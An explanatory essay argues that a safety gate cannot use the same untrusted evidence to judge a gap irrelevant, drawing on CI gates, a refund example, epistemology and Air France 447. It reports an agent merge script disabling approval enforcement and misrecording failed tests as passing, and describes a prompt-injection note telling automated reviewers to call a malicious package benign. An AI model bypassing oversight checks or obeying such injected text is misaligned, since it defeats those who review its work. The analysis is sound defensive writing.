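# Why a safety gate cannot use untrusted evidence to decide its own relevance

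## Safety gates, evidence and abstention

A safety gate is a check that determines whether an action may go ahead. Software teams place gates before steps that are hard to undo, such as merging new code into a product or paying out money. A gate computes its verdict from evidence, meaning records, program facts or measurements. When that evidence is too unreliable to settle the matter, a well-designed gate abstains, which means it returns "unable to determine" and blocks the action. Abstentions delay work, so the gate's owners look for ways to reduce them. An obvious way is to let a case through if the unreliable part of the evidence is irrelevant to it. Owners often judge that relevance from the same unreliable evidence, which makes the reasoning circular. The argument against doing so has no settled name, and no single paper seems to set it out in full. Its parts come from static analysis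 (the study of programs without running them), anomaly detection and recent work on AI agents.

A common kind of gate controls which changes enter a shared copy of code. A programmer or AI agent prepares a change on a separate copy, then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared copy. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a gate at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. A pull request could be merged only if somebody other than its author had approved it and an automated check named "test" had passed. The gate's evidence consisted of an approval record and a test result.

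Safety gates of this kind matter more now. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Kainan and Hershman, *Agentic process evidence*, 2026). Engineers still approve that code, but they rely more on the gate's checks when they did not write the code themselves. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) add that the gate's verdict must be binding, because otherwise the agent can ignore it. They also point out that a gate passes faulty work if its rule does not describe the fault.

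### A release gate that passed without checking

The simplest gate has two verdicts, pass and fail. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) documents how such a gate went wrong. The gate was part of a release pipeline, the automated steps that deliver a new version of a program to its users. The program searched stored sensor data for certain conditions, and the gate ran test cases that paired each condition with the result the program should give. Two of the cases tested for false positives, where the correct result was to find nothing. A separate section held eight consistency checks.

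On the recorded run, the gate returned a pass after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of the two false-positive checks and only six of the eight consistency checks. Nobody had set up one of the databases in that environment, so every case that read from it raised an error, and the pipeline marked those cases "unavailable". That marking was accurate, but the gate should not have returned a pass with those cases unavailable.

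For false positives, the gate counted violations among the cases that had produced a result and passed if there were none. No case had produced a result, so it passed. The consistency rule used a logical "and" to combine the results of the cases that had run, and failed the build only if the outcome equalled False. Six of the eight cases had run without an inconsistency, so the outcome was not False, and the two missing cases could not change that. If none of the eight had run, the code would have produced a placeholder for "no answer", which does not equal False, so the rule still would not have failed the build.

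Jeon traces both errors to the set of cases the gate used to compute its verdict. The set included only cases that had produced a result, so cases that failed to run were never counted, and nothing in the set showed how many were missing. The correct number was available from the case definitions, but the gate never checked its count against them. Builds kept passing for about two weeks. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time, which most people take as good news.

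The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks a release just as a violation does. The gate now also takes the number of expected checks from the case definitions and compares it with the number that ran. The next build failed on the same six-of-eight result that had been passing for two weeks. It passed again once the team had closed the underlying gaps and the gate's two counts were eight of eight and seven of seven. Six of the eleven tests for the new decision rule failed against the old code.

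The third verdict would have been of little use without the count, because the gate needed a way to detect that evidence was missing. The count worked because the missing database could leave the set of results empty but could not shorten the list of case definitions. That list is an example of an expected inventory, a predetermined list of the records or checks that should exist.

This evidence comes from one gate in a deployment that Jeon anonymized, so readers cannot inspect it. The repaired gate checks only whether each check ran, so a pass does not show that the program detects what it should. Separate work on the same system found a detector still firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the build would still have passed.

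Widely used tools build in the same confusion by design. On GitHub, where many teams host and merge their code, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the check is required, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. But GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* states that a whole workflow skipped because of which files changed stays "pending" and does block the merge. CircleCI, which runs automated checks for its customers, announced in *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* that it planned in 2025 to report skipped jobs as successful, as GitHub does. It postponed the change after users objected, and later dropped it. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* gives as one reason that required checks should have to run.

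### Gaps and untrusted evidence

A gap is a place where evidence the gate needs is missing or unreadable. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, offers a finer vocabulary, as part of a method for specifying how AI agents in businesses must behave. Each item of required evidence receives one of four statuses while the agent runs:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a value |
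| Empty match | The lookup worked and found nothing |
| Lookup error | The lookup failed |
| Stale | The value is older than the rules allow |

If any required item is unresolved, the agent must name the missing item and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. Song distinguishes these two outcomes from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, because insufficient evidence and an unclear question need different remedies.

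A small program in the same paper shows what goes wrong without the statuses. It spreads a demand for 600 kilowatts over two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts to spare, and the record for the other is missing. The ordinary version of the program used a common idiom that replaces a missing number with zero, so it reported an unconfirmed shortage of 200 kilowatts. Song's version returned "insufficient evidence" and named the site. When the second site had a confirmed capacity of zero, both versions correctly reported the 200-kilowatt shortage.

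An empty match is harder to handle than a failed lookup. Song notes that whether "found nothing" means "there is nothing" depends on how much of the world the source covers. A search that finds no suspicious payments is reassuring if the database holds every payment. If half of them never reached the database, the result is weak evidence, but the search still runs normally and nothing in the database shows that payments are missing.

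Evidence like this is untrusted, meaning it may be wrong, incomplete or altered in ways the gate cannot detect from that evidence. Untrusted evidence need not involve wrongdoing; Jeon's gate went wrong because of an ordinary setup fault, with no attacker involved. Cryptographic signatures do not solve the problem. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but Kainan and Hershman state that it does not show that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

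Whether a gate should abstain when material is missing or unreadable depends on who had to supply it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers an agent that must produce a data file for a gate to check. If the agent's file is unreadable, the gate should reject the work and the agent should try again. If the gate's own reference data is unreadable, another attempt by the agent cannot help, and the gate has to report an abstention. The unreadable files can be identical byte for byte in the two cases, but whoever writes the gate can record before the run who has to supply each file.

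Bhardwaj and colleagues arrived at this rule after getting it wrong. Twenty-four of their own checkers had been labelling empty or malformed work "could not judge", so 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test cases dropped out of the statistics and the error rate on the rest looked perfect. Uncounted abstentions can make a gate look better than it is, much as the missing checks did for Jeon's.

### How gates for AI agents abstain

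The three-valued verdict is older than current agents. In runtime verification, a monitor checks a program against a stated property while the program runs. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines the monitor's output as true if the observations so far establish the property, false if they establish its opposite, and "?" otherwise.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI agents that answer questions about company finances. It splits the checking into five protocols, which cover whether the information was public at the relevant date, the sources contain the figures, the figures are comparable, the arithmetic holds and the agent used the right formula. The final gate accepts an answer only if every applicable protocol passes, and rejects it if any protocol proves a violation. The gate abstains if no protocol proves a violation but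 an applicable one cannot finish its check, or if no protocol applies.

The test covered 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers, while FinVerify accepted 21. However, FinVerify rejected 65 correct answers, compared with the judge's 12. It also abstained on 67 answers, of which the published counts imply that 34 were wrong and 33 were correct. There would be good reason to release the correct ones, but passing all 67 would have raised the number of wrong answers accepted from 21 to 55.

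FinVerify also has to decide which protocols apply, and its method has a weakness. Fixed rules make the decision, but on the standard pathway they use a record that a language model has extracted from the question, the documents and the agent's own account. Software confirms that each quotation in the record appears in the documents, but not that the model attached the right period or unit to a number. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often such mistakes affect later checks. Extraction errors can give a check the wrong input or prevent it from running at all. For example, the check on publication dates applies only if the system has identified a cut-off date. If the model overlooks that date, the check is skipped rather than abstaining.

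Other designs name their verdicts differently. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) uses allow, review and deny, and sends an action to review when required evidence is missing or no rule covers the action. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses only "met" and "unmet". A criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet and is marked as missing evidence. The label matters little as long as an undecided case cannot pass and a reader can tell it from a proven violation.

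### The refund example

Suppose a payment program must never refund money without checking that the person asking has permission. One function, `refund()`, sends the money. The owners install a gate that examines every change before it merges. The gate's evidence is a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. The gate passes a change if the map is complete and every route to `refund()` goes through a permission check, and it fails a change if it finds a route without one.

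The map has 30 unresolved calls, where the analysis cannot tell which function the program calls, for example because the program picks the function by a name it reads while running. Since any of these calls might lead to `refund()`, the gate abstains on every change, including a spelling correction in a help page.

Then somebody proposes to tidy up the code. At present the permission check sits inside `refund()`. The call graph shows only one caller, `admin_refund()`, and the change moves the check there:

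```
BEFORE                          AFTER

admin_refund(order):            admin_refund(order):
    refund(order)                   check_permission()
                                    refund(order)

refund(order):                  refund(order):
    check_permission()              send_money(order)
    send_money(order)
```

On the map, the only route to the payment runs through `admin_refund()`, and so through the check. In the running program, one of the 30 unresolved calls, in a file that the change does not touch, can also reach `refund()`. This was harmless before the change because the check was inside `refund()`. After the change, that call sends money without a check.

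The gate correctly abstains on this change. But its output is the same as for the spelling mistake, so the owners have no reason to examine this change more closely.

### The pressure to narrow

A verdict that never varies gives readers no information about the case at hand. Runtime verification has this problem with some properties that say something will eventually happen, because no finite observation can settle whether it will. A traditional monitor for such a property always returns "inconclusive", as Fischer notes in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025). Fischer replaces the fixed verdicts with predictions and a confidence score. The owners of the refund gate have the more practical concern that a constant verdict stops them from shipping anything.

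People tend to bypass a gate they cannot get past. At Bashi AI, the agents worked through an account that could also change the gate's settings. On 29 September 2026 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, the merge script turned off enforcement before individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards. With enforcement off, the only remaining check was the script's own reading of the test results. On 1 October it read the wrong status and recorded four merges as passing, although three had failed the test and the fourth was merged before any test had started. Manji reports that 18 of the 59 merges in that five-day period lacked the evidence the gate required. The case is only indirect evidence about gates that abstain on everything, because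 these merges were short of approvals and test results and the team was in a hurry. But it suggests that a team is unlikely to keep a gate that always abstains, since this team disabled one that usually let its changes through.

Song measures needless caution as a fault. An "avoidable abstention" is a refusal or a referral to a person when the evidence and the authority to act were both present, and a release can fail for having too many of them. This is meant to stop an agent from passing its safety tests by referring everything to a person.

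Instead of switching the gate off, its owners can narrow it by declaring some gaps irrelevant, which turns some abstentions into passes. Narrowing needs a relevance test, a rule that decides whether a gap bears on the case being judged. Owners might count only the gaps in code that the change touches, or pass any change that adds no new gaps. They have good reason to want such a test, because 29 of the 30 unresolved calls in the payment program never lead to `refund()`. A test that set those 29 aside would let the spelling correction through and still stop the refund change. But it would have to identify the one call that matters, and the owners' only record of which calls lead where is the call graph.

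## The argument that narrowing by the same evidence is circular

Suppose the owners of the refund gate build a relevance test from the call graph. The test treats an unresolved call as relevant only if the graph contains a route from that call to `refund()`. But the analysis never worked out where the unresolved calls go, so the graph has no arrows leading out of them. The test therefore finds no routes and marks all 30 calls irrelevant. The gate then passes both the spelling correction and the change that sends money without a permission check.

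The owners would have got the same verdicts by telling the gate to ignore unresolved calls altogether:

| Gate's rule | Spelling correction | Refund change |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain if any call is unresolved | Abstain | Abstain |
| Ignore all unresolved calls | Pass | Pass |
| Ignore unresolved calls with no route to `refund()` on the graph | Pass | Pass |

A subtler test might count an unresolved call as relevant if its file also contains a known call into the payment code. This test would mark some calls as relevant, but it would still miss the dangerous one if that call is its file's only link to the payment code.

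### The argument in five premises

Other kinds of evidence can lead to the same mistake. Let E stand for the evidence that made a gate abstain.

1. The gate abstains because E is unfit to settle whether the change is safe.
2. The gate computes its relevance test from E.
3. The kind of error that makes E unfit can also make a relevant gap look irrelevant.
4. When the test returns "irrelevant", the gate passes the change.
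5. A pass needs support that would probably have been absent if the change were unsafe.

The narrowed pass therefore has no better support than a pass issued directly from E, which the first premise rules out. The reasoning is circular because the owners can accept that E's fault is harmless only if they first trust E on the point where they doubt it.

Probability makes the conclusion more exact. Let R be the result of the relevance test. Since the gate computes R from E, anyone who has E can work out R, and learning R adds nothing:

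P(safe | E and R) = P(safe | E)

The gate abstained because it could not establish that the right-hand side was high enough for a pass, and the left-hand side is the same number. But the equation assumes that the gate has already drawn every consequence of E. A real gate may have missed something that a second computation on the same evidence would reveal, and the best objections to the first two premises rely on that possibility.

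### When the same evidence can settle relevance

An abstention does not always mean that the evidence is poor. The refund gate abstains whenever a call is unresolved, although 29 of the 30 unresolved calls are harmless, so its owners could answer the first premise by saying that E was good enough and the rule was too strict. Sometimes that will be true, and the remedy is then a better rule for reading E, with a reason to think the new rule is correct. The owners cannot use the harmlessness of the 29 calls as that reason, because the call graph does not show it. To learn it, somebody would have to read the code around each call or watch where the calls go while the program runs.

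A better objection to the second premise is that evidence can be unfit for one question and fit for another. Suppose the first site in Song's data-centre example had 700 kilowatts to spare, more than the total demand of 600, while the second site's record was still missing. Spare capacity cannot fall below zero, so the program could meet the demand whatever the missing record contained. The program could therefore establish from the record it had that the missing one was irrelevant.

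That narrowing is sound because the answer is the same for every value the missing record could hold. It also requires the first record to be correct, so the owners need some reason to think that whatever lost one record did not corrupt the other. The refund gate fails the first condition because the answer changes if an unresolved call leads to `refund()`, and the analysis could not determine whether it does. The argument therefore allows a gate to use the same files twice, as long as the relevance test does not depend on the part that the fault may have damaged.

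### Errors that run in one direction

A serious objection to the third premise is that some evidence errs only on the safe side. An over-approximate call graph, for example, includes every call that can happen and perhaps some that cannot. If such a graph contains no route to `refund()`, no route exists. A relevance test based on it may flag harmless calls for review, but it cannot exclude a dangerous one.

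The objection holds for graphs of that kind, and static analysis has methods for building them. But the owners have to know which way their graph errs, and they can learn this only from how the analysis works, because a graph with missing calls can look like a complete graph of a simpler program. The refund graph omits the destinations of 30 calls, so it errs in the dangerous direction. If every arrow it contains is correct, any route on the graph is real, but a route missing from the graph may still exist in the program.

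Owners might also object that an error that can happen may still be very rare. Every gate accepts some risk, and a relevance test that was wrong once in a million changes would be better than most human reviewers. But the owners can't use the call graph to measure the error rate, because their count would omit the same calls the graph omits. They need a sample that they have checked some other way.

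### What a pass requires

After the gate sets a gap aside, its other checks still run and can fail the change. The refund gate, for example, would still fail a change if the graph showed an unchecked route to the payment. But when the gap is the only thing blocking a change, setting it aside decides the verdict, and this is the case the fourth premise describes. A team could instead use the relevance test to choose which abstentions people look at first, and keep every change blocked until somebody has looked. The fourth premise would then be false, and the argument would not apply.

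The fifth premise resembles a condition on knowledge that philosophers call sensitivity, which says that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* attributes the condition to Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, and notes the serious problem that some ordinary knowledge gained by induction does not satisfy it. If the condition is too strict for human knowledge, the fifth premise may also ask too much of a safety gate.

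The premise asks for less than sensitivity does, because it says only that the support would *probably* have been absent. It is also a requirement on an instrument, so it can stand even if sensitivity fails as a theory of knowledge. The purpose of a gate is to separate safe changes from unsafe ones. How well a pass does this depends on the ratio

P(pass | change is safe) / P(pass | change is unsafe).

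If the ratio is 1, a pass gives no information about whether a change is safe, regardless of how often changes turn out to be safe. The refund gate's map-based test has this defect for changes whose only danger comes through an unresolved call, because the gate passes them just as it would pass safe changes.

How the evidence would fail also matters. The encyclopedia reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if vision went wrong at random, people would notice because it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, while systematic errors might never produce an inconsistency. Similarly, a call graph with random errors would soon show calls to functions that do not exist. But a call graph that always omits calls chosen by name at run time can be consistent, so checking it for contradictions would not reveal the omissions.

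### The gas gauge

Philosophers call a closely related pattern of reasoning bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and Briesen lays it out step by step in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne drives a car whose gas gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so or to think otherwise. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge matched the tank on this occasion. After many repetitions, she has an unbroken record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank independently, for example with a dipstick.

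Roxanne's record would be very strong evidence if she were entitled to it. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, supposes that the gauge has five possible readings, so a gauge that picked among them at random would have about one chance in ten million of being right ten days in a row. But Roxanne would have recorded ten matches even with a broken gauge, because she judges the tank's contents by reading the gauge. The owners of the refund gate could compile a similar record by noting each month that the call graph has never shown a dismissed call leading to `refund()`.

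Vogel criticized reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends to any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the person knows the source is reliable. Such theories, he argued, make it too easy to know that a source is reliable.

Philosophers still disagree about what to do about this. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is unwarranted, and that modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's conclusion. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises the question of why nobody may use a legitimate method to certify itself. William Alston, who named epistemic circularity, gave one answer, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own track record can show that it is, but the same procedure would also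 approve unreliable sources, and people who ask about a source want to tell the good ones from the bad.

The gate's owners are in a worse position than Roxanne because the gate has found a specific fault in its evidence, while she merely does not know whether her gauge is reliable. The encyclopedia, drawing on Michael Bergmann, gives the example of someone who has come to doubt their colour vision. They cannot remove the doubt by reasoning from their beliefs about the colours they see, because it already applies to those beliefs. This view is widely but not universally accepted. The encyclopedia also lists a paper in which Frederick Schmitt argues that circular arguments can answer doubts about reliability. Even so, someone who thinks Roxanne's reasoning is acceptable can consistently reject the gate's.

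The comparison has a limit, because Roxanne wants to show that her gauge is reliable in general, while a relevance test only has to show that a particular gap does no harm. As the data-centre example shows, evidence with a gap can sometimes show this through the part that the gap doesn't affect. Roxanne has no such part to use, because everything she believes about the tank comes from the gauge.

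### Tests that cannot come out against their hypothesis

A more exact diagnosis comes from Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010). He starts from an old idea, that an investigation which cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
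- The investigator knows at the start that the investigation will not justify believing the claim is false.
- The investigator knows at the start that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification does not allow investigations like this, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. In one of his examples, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if he has any and convincing inventions if he does not. The king knows that the jester will obey, so he expects to hear such stories either way. The rumour is in fact right, and every story is true. According to Titelbaum, the king still has no justification for believing the rumour.

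For the refund gate, the claim is that none of the 30 unresolved calls affects the change. The owners have no justification for this claim when the gate abstains. They also know in advance that the test cannot return "relevant", because the graph has no arrows out of those calls. If they treat "irrelevant" as justification, they will have justification whenever the claim is true and will never have any against it, which makes their test a no-lose investigation. The test is right about the 29 harmless calls in the way that the jester's stories are right, and this gives the owners no reason to believe it.

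A test can meet this standard even if it has always given the same answer. Titelbaum points out that drilling for oil is a fair test even when there is oil directly below, since the driller does not know that beforehand. Likewise, a relevance test that has always returned "irrelevant" may be a good one. It fails the standard if its owners can predict every result from the way they built it.

Vogel himself doubted that a fixed outcome is a defect. The process by which people know that they are conscious can have only one result, and it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that nobody can ever investigate whether they are conscious without already having justification to believe it, so the first condition fails. The gate did meet that condition when it abstained, because it could investigate its question without already having justification for the answer.

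The subtler test, which looks for known payment calls in the same file, falls outside Titelbaum's definition because it can return "relevant". It may catch some dangerous calls, but it cannot support a pass when the unresolved call is the file's only link to the payment code, because it would then return "irrelevant" whether or not the call was dangerous. Being no-lose is therefore enough to discredit a relevance test, but a test can also fail the fifth premise without being no-lose.

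### Where trust ends

The argument may seem to rule out relying on any evidence. If owners cannot rely on a source until something else has shown it to be reliable, they will need evidence about that other source too, and so on without end. No gate could operate if its owners first had to prove every log, compiler and clock reliable. The ancient sceptics raised this difficulty, now called the problem of the criterion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the wish to avoid it may be one reason some theories of knowledge allow circular support.

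But the argument does not require that, because owners may still trust a source they have no particular reason to doubt. Crispin Wright defends a similar position, that people are entitled to accept some basic sources without evidence that they are reliable. The owners of the refund gate may have first trusted the call graph in this way. Once the analysis reported 30 unresolved calls, they had a definite reason to doubt the graph about those calls and could no longer assume it was complete there.

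Alston defended our reliance on perception and memory partly on the ground that we cannot suspend all belief. That reason does not apply to a gate, which can abstain on a case. The delay may cause serious problems, but the owners cannot say that they had no alternative to using the faulty evidence.

Some evidence must still be trusted without proof. Jeon's repaired gate depends on its list of case definitions, and its count would not reveal a deleted definition. But the list is independent evidence, meaning that the fault behind the gap, in that case a missing database, could not also have corrupted it. A dipstick similarly provides independent evidence for checking a gas gauge.

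### The asymmetry rule

The argument supports a rule that a gate may widen an abstention on untrusted evidence, but may not narrow one on that evidence alone. The gate needs only a reason for doubt to abstain, but it needs evidence of safety before it passes a change. If it abstains because a doubtful record suggests that a gap matters, and the record is wrong, somebody loses time on a harmless change. If it passes a change because a doubtful record suggests that the gap does not matter, and the record is wrong, an unsafe change gets through, perhaps without anyone looking at it.

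The rule also limits what a corrupt source can do. If untrusted evidence can only add abstentions, no mistake or forgery in it can turn a blocked change into a pass, so the owners do not have to predict what form the corruption will take.

Barnett analyses a puzzle about testimony that shows the same asymmetry in numbers. On an imaginary island, knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either. If he says that he is a knight, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that he is one:

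P(knight | says "I am a knight") = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔

If he says instead that some other islander is a knight, and Carol again has no idea whether that islander is a knight or a fool, the probability that he is right is ¾. His claim to be a knight himself is less reliable, because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight. That claim raises the probability that he is a knight only from ½ to ⅔. If he says that he is a fool, the probability falls to zero, since no knight would say so.

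These figures also show that a favourable self-report can be informative. Barnett finds that for some highly credible sources, it is worth more than their word on other matters. However, a gate that guards payments needs a probability far higher than ⅔, and the benefit can vanish if the source may be systematically wrong. Somebody who edits a log to hide a payment behaves less like a fool than like a knave, who always answers incorrectly. If the man is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, his claim to be a knight raises the probability that he is one from ⅓ to ⅖. But a knave would also make that claim, so the probability that he is a knave rises by the same amount, and the chance that his next answer is correct stays at ½.

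The word "alone" in the rule allows untrusted evidence to contribute to a pass when independent evidence supports it. This follows Barnett's argument that ignoring a source of unknown reliability is as unjustified as believing it. However, the rule also lets anyone who can write to the evidence stall the work by creating gaps, and noisy records will stall it even without an attacker. The rule protects against unsafe passes but does nothing to reduce what Song calls avoidable abstentions.

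### A gate that has to read untrusted input

Many gates judge untrusted material, and the asymmetry rule seems at first to forbid them from ever passing any of it. GitHub Next's *Canary* (2026) describes such a gate, built by a research team at GitHub. Canary examines untrusted material, such as a proposed change to a software package, before a more powerful AI agent reads it. If Canary finds the material harmless, the agent may proceed, so the decision to let the material through is based on reading the material itself.

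GitHub Next illustrates the danger with a diff that adds a script that runs as soon as someone installs the package, and a note in the package's documentation with instructions for automated reviewers to call the package benign and not mention the script. In a real attack, a compromised release of the coding tool Cline differed from the previous version by a single line, which added an installation script that put a separate AI agent on developers' machines.

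Canary gives the material to three language models, called detectors, which have no tools and can return only "harmful" or "harmless". A policy written in advance defines what counts as harm, and ordinary software counts the votes. Two votes for "harmless" let the material through to deeper analysis. Two votes for "harmful" block it, as does any inconclusive result, including missing or malformed answers. An optional lightweight pre-check can run first and block the material early, but it cannot clear it.

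Canary evaluates the diff, which also contains a note claiming that the change is safe. Canary has to read the diff, but a detector can report the installation script in it without relying on the note. Nothing in the diff determines whether the detectors run, what they look for or how the software counts their votes. The check would be circular if the diff could determine any of these, for instance if Canary skipped the detectors whenever the diff contained a description of itself as a documentation-only change. The pre-check follows the asymmetry rule closely, since it can add a block but never remove one.

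Canary's passes also have support from outside the material. GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 already labeled inputs, half of them harmful. The best combination of lightweight detectors let through 4 of the 295 harmful inputs and blocked none of the 295 harmless ones. A pass was therefore about 74 times as likely for a harmless input as for a harmful one, which is the kind of support the fifth premise requires. The labels provided an independent check on Canary, as a dipstick would on Roxanne's fuel gauge. The harmful inputs came from existing collections, though, so the ratio could be much lower against an attacker who writes text to defeat Canary's detectors. The passes would then be less reliable, but still not circular.

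### Conflicts of interest and prompt injection

A conflict of interest can be mistaken for circularity. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher, thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The man has a motive to say yes, which is a conflict of interest, but the test is also circular because his answer is only as reliable as the honesty in question. Roxanne's case is circular but involves no conflict of interest, since a gas gauge has no motives.

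Circularity and conflict of interest also have different remedies. A team can deal with a conflict of interest by appointing a different judge, but removing the circularity requires different evidence. An impartial outsider who has only the call graph will dismiss the same dangerous call that the owners dismissed. Even an owner who badly wants to ship can establish that a call is harmless by inspecting the code that chooses its destination.

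Prompt injection is an attack in which text in a model's input acts as an instruction to the model. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that the attack is possible because a model mixes untrusted input with trusted instructions and confuses the two. The note to automated reviewers in GitHub Next's example is an attempted prompt injection. The refund gate's relevance test is circular even though the gate has no language model and nobody has planted any text. Prompt injection can also defeat a gate that has no relevance test, by making a model return "pass".

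Suppose an AI agent reads a diff to decide whether it needs review, and the diff contains a false note that the change affects only documentation. The note gives no instruction, so an agent that resisted every injected command could still believe it and skip the review. Asking a model whether someone has manipulated it is also circular. Schneier and Raghavan observe that AI systems cannot verify their own integrity, because the verification would use the same corrupted mechanisms.

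## How far untrusted evidence may count

Under the asymmetry rule, a gate's owners may still narrow an abstention if they have independent evidence. To judge whether a source is independent, they should ask whether the fault that caused the gap could also have changed the relevance test's result.

Two sources can look separate and still fail for the same reason. Suppose the owners of the refund gate buy a second call-graph tool from another company, and dismiss an unresolved call only if neither tool finds a route from it to `refund()`. The tools share no code, but both read the same source files, which do not contain the name that the program reads while running, so both miss the same call. A developer who opens the settings file that supplies the name has independent evidence, because whatever left the arrow off the graph did not affect that file.

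A source may also be independent of one fault but not of another. A backup copy of a payment log is independent of a disk failure on the main server, so it can show what the lost entries contained. But if the payment program never wrote an entry, the backup won't have it either.

Engineers often guard against faults by installing several copies of an instrument, but the copies can share a cause of failure. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, dealt with such a case involving sensors that measure an airliner's angle of attack, the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing. Manufacturing had left machining oil in some sensors. The oil thickened in the cold of cruising flight and slowed or reduced the movement of the sensor's vane. This could happen to several sensors on the same aircraft at once.

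Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sensors sticks on one flight in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three stick on the same flight once in a billion flights, but if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a residue that affects all three, this happens about once in 10,000 flights, or 100,000 times as often. Each sensor is as reliable as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Comparing them in flight might not reveal it either, since three stuck sensors can give the same reading.

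### The stall warning on Air France 447

In the crash of Air France flight 447, the hazard removed the evidence that would have revealed it. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, gives a detailed account in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

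A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too large for air to flow smoothly over it. It loses much of its lift, and the pilots have to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally keep the angle below that point. But by 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that the computers use to work out airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without this protection. The pilots still had an audible stall warning, which sounds when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold.

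The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then it stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. According to FlightGlobal, the captain, called back from a rest break, entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped.

The warning stopped because the computers mark all three angle-of-attack readings invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, and the warning cannot sound without a valid reading. The BEA explains that the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle, and that the rule was meant above all to prevent false warnings. The rule seems reasonable, because an airliner moving at less than 60 knots is normally on the ground, where it cannot stall.

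On this flight, the copilot's probe had cleared of ice by 2:10:46 at the latest, and the BEA considers the speeds measured on both pilots' sides valid from that moment. The stall itself later pushed the measured speeds below 60 knots. By about 2:12 the angle of attack averaged around 40 degrees, and forward-facing tubes give readings that are too low when the air comes from so far below. The rule therefore fails the test of independence, because the stall that the angle readings would have revealed also caused the low speeds that made the computers discard those readings.

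The stall warning could only sound or stay silent. Without a valid reading, the system could not determine whether the aircraft was stalled, but the pilots heard silence, as they would in safe flight.

The rule also made the warning sound when the pilot lowered the nose, as a recovery requires, because the readings became valid again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which increased the angle of attack, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. The warning restarted ten times after the long activation ended.

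In the first seconds, the ice that disabled the automatic protection had already interfered in a different way with the warning meant to stand in for it. The warning's threshold depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which the computers also derive from the Pitot probes. A brief warning at 2:10:13 should have lasted about two seconds longer and then sounded again at 2:10:17. The BEA thinks the iced probes probably gave abnormally low Mach numbers, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle at that time.

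### A signal that could have replaced airspeed

Ground speed may be a better source. To work out when the warning should have sounded in the first minute, the investigators calculated the Mach number from ground speed, wind and air temperature, and their result closely matched the recorded Mach number. Inertial units on board can supply ground speed by sensing the aircraft's movements from inside, so neither ice in the probes nor a steep airflow affects it.

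The wind figure needs more care, because the aircraft calculates it by comparing ground speed with airspeed. The BEA gives the example of an A330 flying at 461 knots through the air into a 30-knot headwind, which means a ground speed of 431 knots. If ice reduces the measured Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3, the calculated airspeed falls to 182 knots and the calculated wind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. Suppose a computer then tried to check the airspeed by subtracting the wind from the ground speed:

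431 − 249 = 182 knots

The check would confirm the false airspeed exactly, because the ice affects the calculated wind even though it doesn't affect ground speed. The check works only with a wind figure from before the icing or from a forecast.

Even a rough check could have shown that the 60-knot rule did not apply. The last recorded vertical speed was 10,912 feet per minute downwards, or about 108 knots, so air was passing the aircraft at well over 60 knots whatever its forward speed. The instruments derive vertical speed mainly from static air pressure and measured accelerations, so a low reading from the Pitot probes has little effect on it.

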